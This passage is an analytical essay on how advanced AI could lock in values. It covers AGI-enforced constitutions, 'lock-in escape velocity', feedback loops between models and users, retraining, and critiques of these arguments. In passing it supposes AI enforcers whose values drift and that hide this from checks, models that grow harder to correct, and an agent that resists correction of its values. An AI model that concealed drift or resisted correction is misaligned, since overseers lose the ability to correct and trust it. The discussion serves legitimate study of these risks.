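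Their case for consistency is strongest if date 0 was a fair starting point, for instance because both partners joined then and knew the terms. Otherwise, it is hard to see why equality at date 0 should matter more than equality at date 10. There was a similar problem with Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which was bound to the preferences it had on one Monday.

An AI system that serves many people could face the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that developers almost always apply RLHF to judgements pooled from several people. If a system reset everyone to equal weight before each decision, it could abandon long-term plans even though nobody's preferences had changed. If it carried the original weights forward, its less patient users would gradually lose their influence over its decisions.

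Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people agree on standards than have their preferences added up. If Ann's and Ben's satisfaction is proportional to money, they could agree that Ann pays Ben 2 at date 0 in return for waiting, which is more than the 1.58 he would lose and slightly less than the 2.10 she would gain. At date 1, however, Ben would already have the 2 and could gain 3.15 by insisting on the 10. Ann should therefore pay him only if something stops him from reopening the decision or makes reopening it costly for him.

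## How AI could fix values for a long time

A bargain like Ann and Ben's is worth little unless someone enforces it. An AI system might enforce a bargain, or one side's orders, for far longer than any court has lasted. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions built on AGI could pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years.

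Under one definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular moment. Before it, powerful actors could end up adopting many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values from outside it. The set can contain several value systems, and a value system can include rules for its own revision.

### An institution that can consult its founders

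Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates the argument for a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

1. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Or all police and military machines might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building machines that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
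3. It keeps copies of the AGI's network weights in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. The machines that do the daily work keep learning, which changes their weights. The power therefore reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that they still have their original goals.

Human institutions can't take the fourth step. Judges who disagree about the US Constitution can't ask the people who drafted it what they meant. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

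The third step works because computers can repair digital copies. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a given bit before the next check. If a computer resets the bit to the value most copies have, it gets the bit wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, this falls to about one in a hundred million. Both figures assume that the errors are independent.

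Comparing each machine with the original AGI instead of with the previous machine also stops errors from accumulating, as they can when an agent keeps rewriting itself. The institution can correct each error before the next one adds to it. But the original AGI has to understand machines that may have become much more capable than it is, and a machine whose values had drifted might hide it.

Natural disasters, the rulers' own mistakes, rebellion, a new invention or a foreign power could still end such a regime. MacAskill expects advanced AI to help with the first three by predicting disasters, advising the rulers and policing the population. Inventions would stop causing upheaval once society had discovered nearly everything it could. Foreign powers would no longer threaten the regime if one power ruled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no power could conquer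 another.

The argument assumes that people can give an AGI exactly the goal they choose, which developers cannot yet do reliably. It also assumes that someone wants to set up such an institution, and that the institution has what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call "uncontested military and economic dominance", or at least faces no rival able to overthrow it. MacAskill relaxes this last condition. A country could lock in a constitution at home and later become dominant, or keep its share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty if each could inspect the other's police and military AIs and confirm that they would obey the treaty.

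### Holding on for longer and longer

MacAskill wrote his essay in reply to people who think the effects of present actions fade over long periods. They expect values and institutions to keep changing because they always have. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball always comes to rest. In the past, rulers died and could not determine what the next generation would value. MacAskill expects AI to speed up research so much that both limits could disappear within decades.

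Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as software. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

Each generation could also design its successors. Most new minds would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens he had designed to approve of him. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop, even in democracies, once each generation can make the next one agree with it.

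People might even edit their own preferences. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind. Someone else could make himself want to obey a particular teacher and want to keep that desire, so that he would not choose to give it up later.

A regime doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can make itself very likely to last ten years, then uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage. It then has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which last 10,230 years in total, and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty, which last more than ten million. If every stage lasted only ten years, its chance of surviving a thousand years would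 be about 0.6 per cent.

The argument depends on the regime halving its yearly risk of collapse at every stage. Ten stages would already last longer than recorded history, so no past regime can show whether this is possible. MacAskill's closest example is the liberal values in the US Constitution, which have lasted about 250 years in modified form. He thinks they could last far longer if the United States developed superintelligence first and built AGI institutions on them.

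His personal estimate is that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it relied on informal notes by Riedel rather than a detailed technical report.

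### Feedback between models and their users

People can fix values on purpose, through dictatorships or treaties, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way language models could fix them without anyone intending it. The models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose words then become training data for the next models.

In their mathematical model, one AI and n people all estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each takes a new measurement with some random error. Each person combines her measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own with everyone else's. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier report, so she counts that report twice. The AI then learns from the result.

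Let n be the number of people, a the AI's trust in each person, and b each person's trust in the AI, where a trust of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full. The people's reports together add n·a times one person's confidence to the AI's, and the AI's reply adds b times its confidence to each person's. Each round trip therefore multiplies the old confidence by n·a·b.

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone converges on the truth through new measurements. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. The group then becomes ever more certain of an estimate that rests mainly on its earliest measurements and has zero probability of being exactly right.

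With 100 people, the threshold is a = b = 0.1. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, and after ten round trips an early report counts for about a million times as much as it did at first. If both are 0.05, it counts for less than a millionth as much.

Qiu and colleagues regard this as a fairly weak condition, but that depends on how the AI treats a large group. An AI that averaged its users' reports would give each person a trust of 1/n. The product would be b, which is above 1 only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. "False" can also mean only slightly wrong. When a hundred people make independent errors, the average of their early measurements may be close to the truth. The danger is greater if the first reports all share a mistake, because later evidence would hardly shift the group.

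The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these people consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1 nano, which had summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On whether people would remember the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, for example, the average moved from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

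An authority that only averaged opinions would have left the group near 0.5. The move to 0.9 must therefore have come from how the model summarised or revised the statements, which could be a quirk of that model. The simulated people also received no new outside evidence, so the experiment could not show whether facts would have changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public website. They arranged 5.4 million concepts from the conversations in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if randomly chosen concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. For most of the analysis, they used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

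By this measure, users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, but their messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of a model replaced the old one, since most other influences on users change gradually. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which they had data, although one result depended heavily on the choice of measure. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

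The feedback loop could explain the downturns, but so could other causes. For example, a new version might draw people towards different tasks even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the downturns and recommend randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run. Even if the loop was the cause, a narrower range of topics over one year doesn't show that beliefs have become impossible to change.

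### What unstable preferences would do

The rulers in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument know what they want to preserve. Nobody has observed what happens when people with unstable preferences get AI that could fix their values for a long time, so the rest of this comparison is inference from the models of preference change.

Rulers who expect to break their own plans have an extra motive for lock-in. Suppose an assembly discounts hyperbolically, giving a payoff t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t), and has a public fund that could pay out either 100 in year 10 or 160 in year 15. Today it wants to wait for the 160, but in year 10 it will want to take the 100. If it foresees this, it has a reason to put the fund under the control of an AI that will refuse to pay out early. An assembly that discounted at a constant rate would not have this reason, although it might still distrust its successors'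 values.

This motive requires only a fifteen-year lock. But if an assembly dealt with the problem once and for all by fixing its whole list of weights, as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent did, it would bind every later generation to the preferences it held at one date. That date would depend on when the technology became available, and an assembly ten years later would have fixed different preferences.

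A ruler who doesn't foresee his own reversals could cause lock-in by procrastinating. He might take emergency powers and sincerely intend to restore elections, but every year, one more year in office looks slightly better than stopping now. Lattimore and Hutter's postponing agent delays in the same way. If the ruler gets better at holding power while he delays, he could reach MacAskill's escape velocity without ever having decided to rule indefinitely.

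When experience shapes values, the starting point can determine the outcome, as it does for people on either side of the threshold in Becker and Murphy's model of addiction. Suppose each new generation asks an AI about a moral question. The AI tells each person what three randomly chosen members of the previous generation thought, and the person adopts the majority view. If 55 per cent hold a view at first, the share rises to 57 per cent in the next generation, then 61, 66, 74, 83, 92, 98 and 99.9. If 45 per cent hold it, the share falls towards zero just as fast. The majority rule that the computer uses to repair damaged files therefore also removes minority opinions.

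If people instead tired of whatever had become common, opinion could swing back and forth, like the habits of the man who wants wine only after a day without it. No set of values would then stay dominant, even if the cycle lasted a very long time.

A fixed rule could come to require something different if the AGI enforcing it changed its view of the world. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib point out that AIs would be cheap to produce and that their makers could shape their political preferences. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. An AGI might enforce "one person, one vote" faithfully for centuries, then conclude that digital minds are persons, giving control of the state to whoever owned the most computers, even though neither the rule nor the AGI's goal had changed.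 The institution could reload the original AGI and consult it, but someone would first have to explain digital minds to it. Its answer might depend on the explanation, just as current language models' answers depend on how a question is worded.

Retraining, by contrast, replaces a system's values from outside. While retraining is easy, a model's values last only as long as whoever controls its training wants them to. Mazeika and colleagues needed fairly little training to change a small model's ranking of outcomes, but *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to steer as they become more capable and more aware of their situation, and that reversing a settled preference will take more training after a certain point. One proposed test is to measure the smallest change to a model that reverses one of its refusals, and how much ability the model loses as a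 result. If the prediction is correct, developers would have to correct a model's values before that point. If not, values could stay easy to change, but a small group with access to the weights could replace the values of millions of copies at once.

Plan reversals and sensitivity to history can thus make lock-in more likely, while retraining and changes in world model tend to undo it. The effect also depends on whose preferences are unstable. A ruler with unstable preferences may try to lock in values, but an enforcer whose goals can change can't reliably keep them in place.

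### Rivals, trade and learning

Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave out politics. No institution in history has had the dominance that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument requires, so the main question is how one could arise. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups in a democracy would agree to create such an institution. They also doubt that people making a bargain would want one they could never escape, since contracts and laws offer commitments of varying length and strength. The AIs that enforce a regime might also have their own goals and come into conflict with its leaders.

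This objection is strong against lock-in by consent but weaker against lock-in by force, because a group that seizes power doesn't need anyone's agreement. According to Forethought's essay, the future may also not resemble the past, because if AI systems rapidly improve AI, a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than all the others. Goldstein and Salib's reply depends on democratic institutions surviving that period.

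Goldstein and Salib also disagree with MacAskill about space. He worries that if defenders have the advantage, whichever groups first claim the stars could hold them indefinitely. They answer that the first owners of a resource rarely stay in control, because other people invent substitutes or buy them out. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel both lost their early dominance. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse had argued that trade might stop if two owners each wanted as many resources as possible and did not care when they got them, because any exchange that helped one would hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that specialisation could still help both. If one side improves propulsion and the other improves computing, each can get more from the same stars.

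That is a good answer to the claim that trade would stop, but trade need not change anyone's values. Two groups could exchange technology for a million years and remain as fanatical as when they started. Goldstein and Salib do suggest that people who avoid other views to protect their values fall behind as a result. They admit that this leads to moral progress only if open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones.

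Competition also makes it harder to keep an AGI's values from drifting. A stored file can stay the same almost indefinitely, but an AGI that never learned anything new would fall behind rivals that did. An AGI that keeps learning can drift, and checking it takes time. An institution without rivals has time to check thoroughly, but one with strong rivals has to either fall behind or risk drift. The assumption that the institution is dominant therefore matters for keeping its values stable as well as for defending its borders.

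### Whether any lock-in would be good

Someone who cares about the future may think it reckless not to lock in good values, since a fascist regime might otherwise take over one day. MacAskill points out that a fascist could reason the same way about democracy. His proposals in Forethought's essay series aim mainly to keep options open, for example by preventing autocracy and making some commitments explicitly temporary.

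He and the philosopher Toby Ord have also suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib object that a free society would keep changing during that time. At 3 per cent annual growth, its economy would be more than 300 times larger after 200 years. Preventing irreversible change for that long might require bans on settling space or developing AI, and such bans are hard to reconcile with a free society. If an AI instead completed the reflection in an hour, society would have to decide whether to impose its conclusions or let it argue for them like anyone else.

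They also illustrate the risk of trusting a small group with good intentions with a numerical example. Suppose the group's plan to seize power has a 20 per cent chance of producing half of the best possible value and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is 10 per cent of the best possible. A liberal society certain to produce 45 per cent would be a much better choice, even though the plan could produce slightly more. The numbers are invented, and someone who expects less from liberal societies could get a different result.

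Goldstein and Salib doubt that value lock-in matters much for choosing institutions. They argue that markets can make selfish people better off, so a good future may not require moral progress. They concede that they measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consisted of particular goods such as friendship or art.

The concession matters more if people can design preferences. If a population were designed to be content with very little, a market would satisfy that population's preferences almost perfectly. A recommender system that has turned a user into a conspiracy theorist also satisfies that user's new preferences. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in these cases needs a standard other than preference satisfaction, and has reason to fear that lock-in could make the mistake permanent.

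"Liberalism forever" would itself be a lasting constraint on the future. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it lets people remove bad leaders and reverse bad policies, and they expect this to matter more as lock-in becomes easier. But democracy can last only if something protects it from people who would use democratic means to end it. Goldstein and Salib consider two responses to cheaply produced AI voters: weighting votes to protect minorities, or placing some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary laws. Fixing a procedure leaves later generations much freer than fixing its results, but both let people today settle some questions that later generations cannot reopen.

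### How developers provide for revision

AI companies already write down the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, so changing the text changes the aim of later training but doesn't directly change models already in use. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that a model's behaviour may not always match the document.

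In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues note that the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models and that the first quality it lists is being "broadly safe", which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model with this quality would let its developers correct its values, unlike Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

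OpenAI describes its equivalent, the Model Spec, as an "evolving document". The company has changed it substantially since the first version in 2024 and has a process for changing individual parts in response to experience and feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company made some changes where they did not.

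These arrangements make it less likely that a model's present values will become permanent by accident. But because the companies still decide what to change, the arrangements offer little protection if a company, or a government that controls it, wants to entrench its own values. Public surveys could give other people more influence, but Qiu and colleagues' model suggests that if respondents formed their opinions partly by talking to the company's models, some of their agreement may result from the company's earlier choices. The company would be wrong to count that agreement as independent support.
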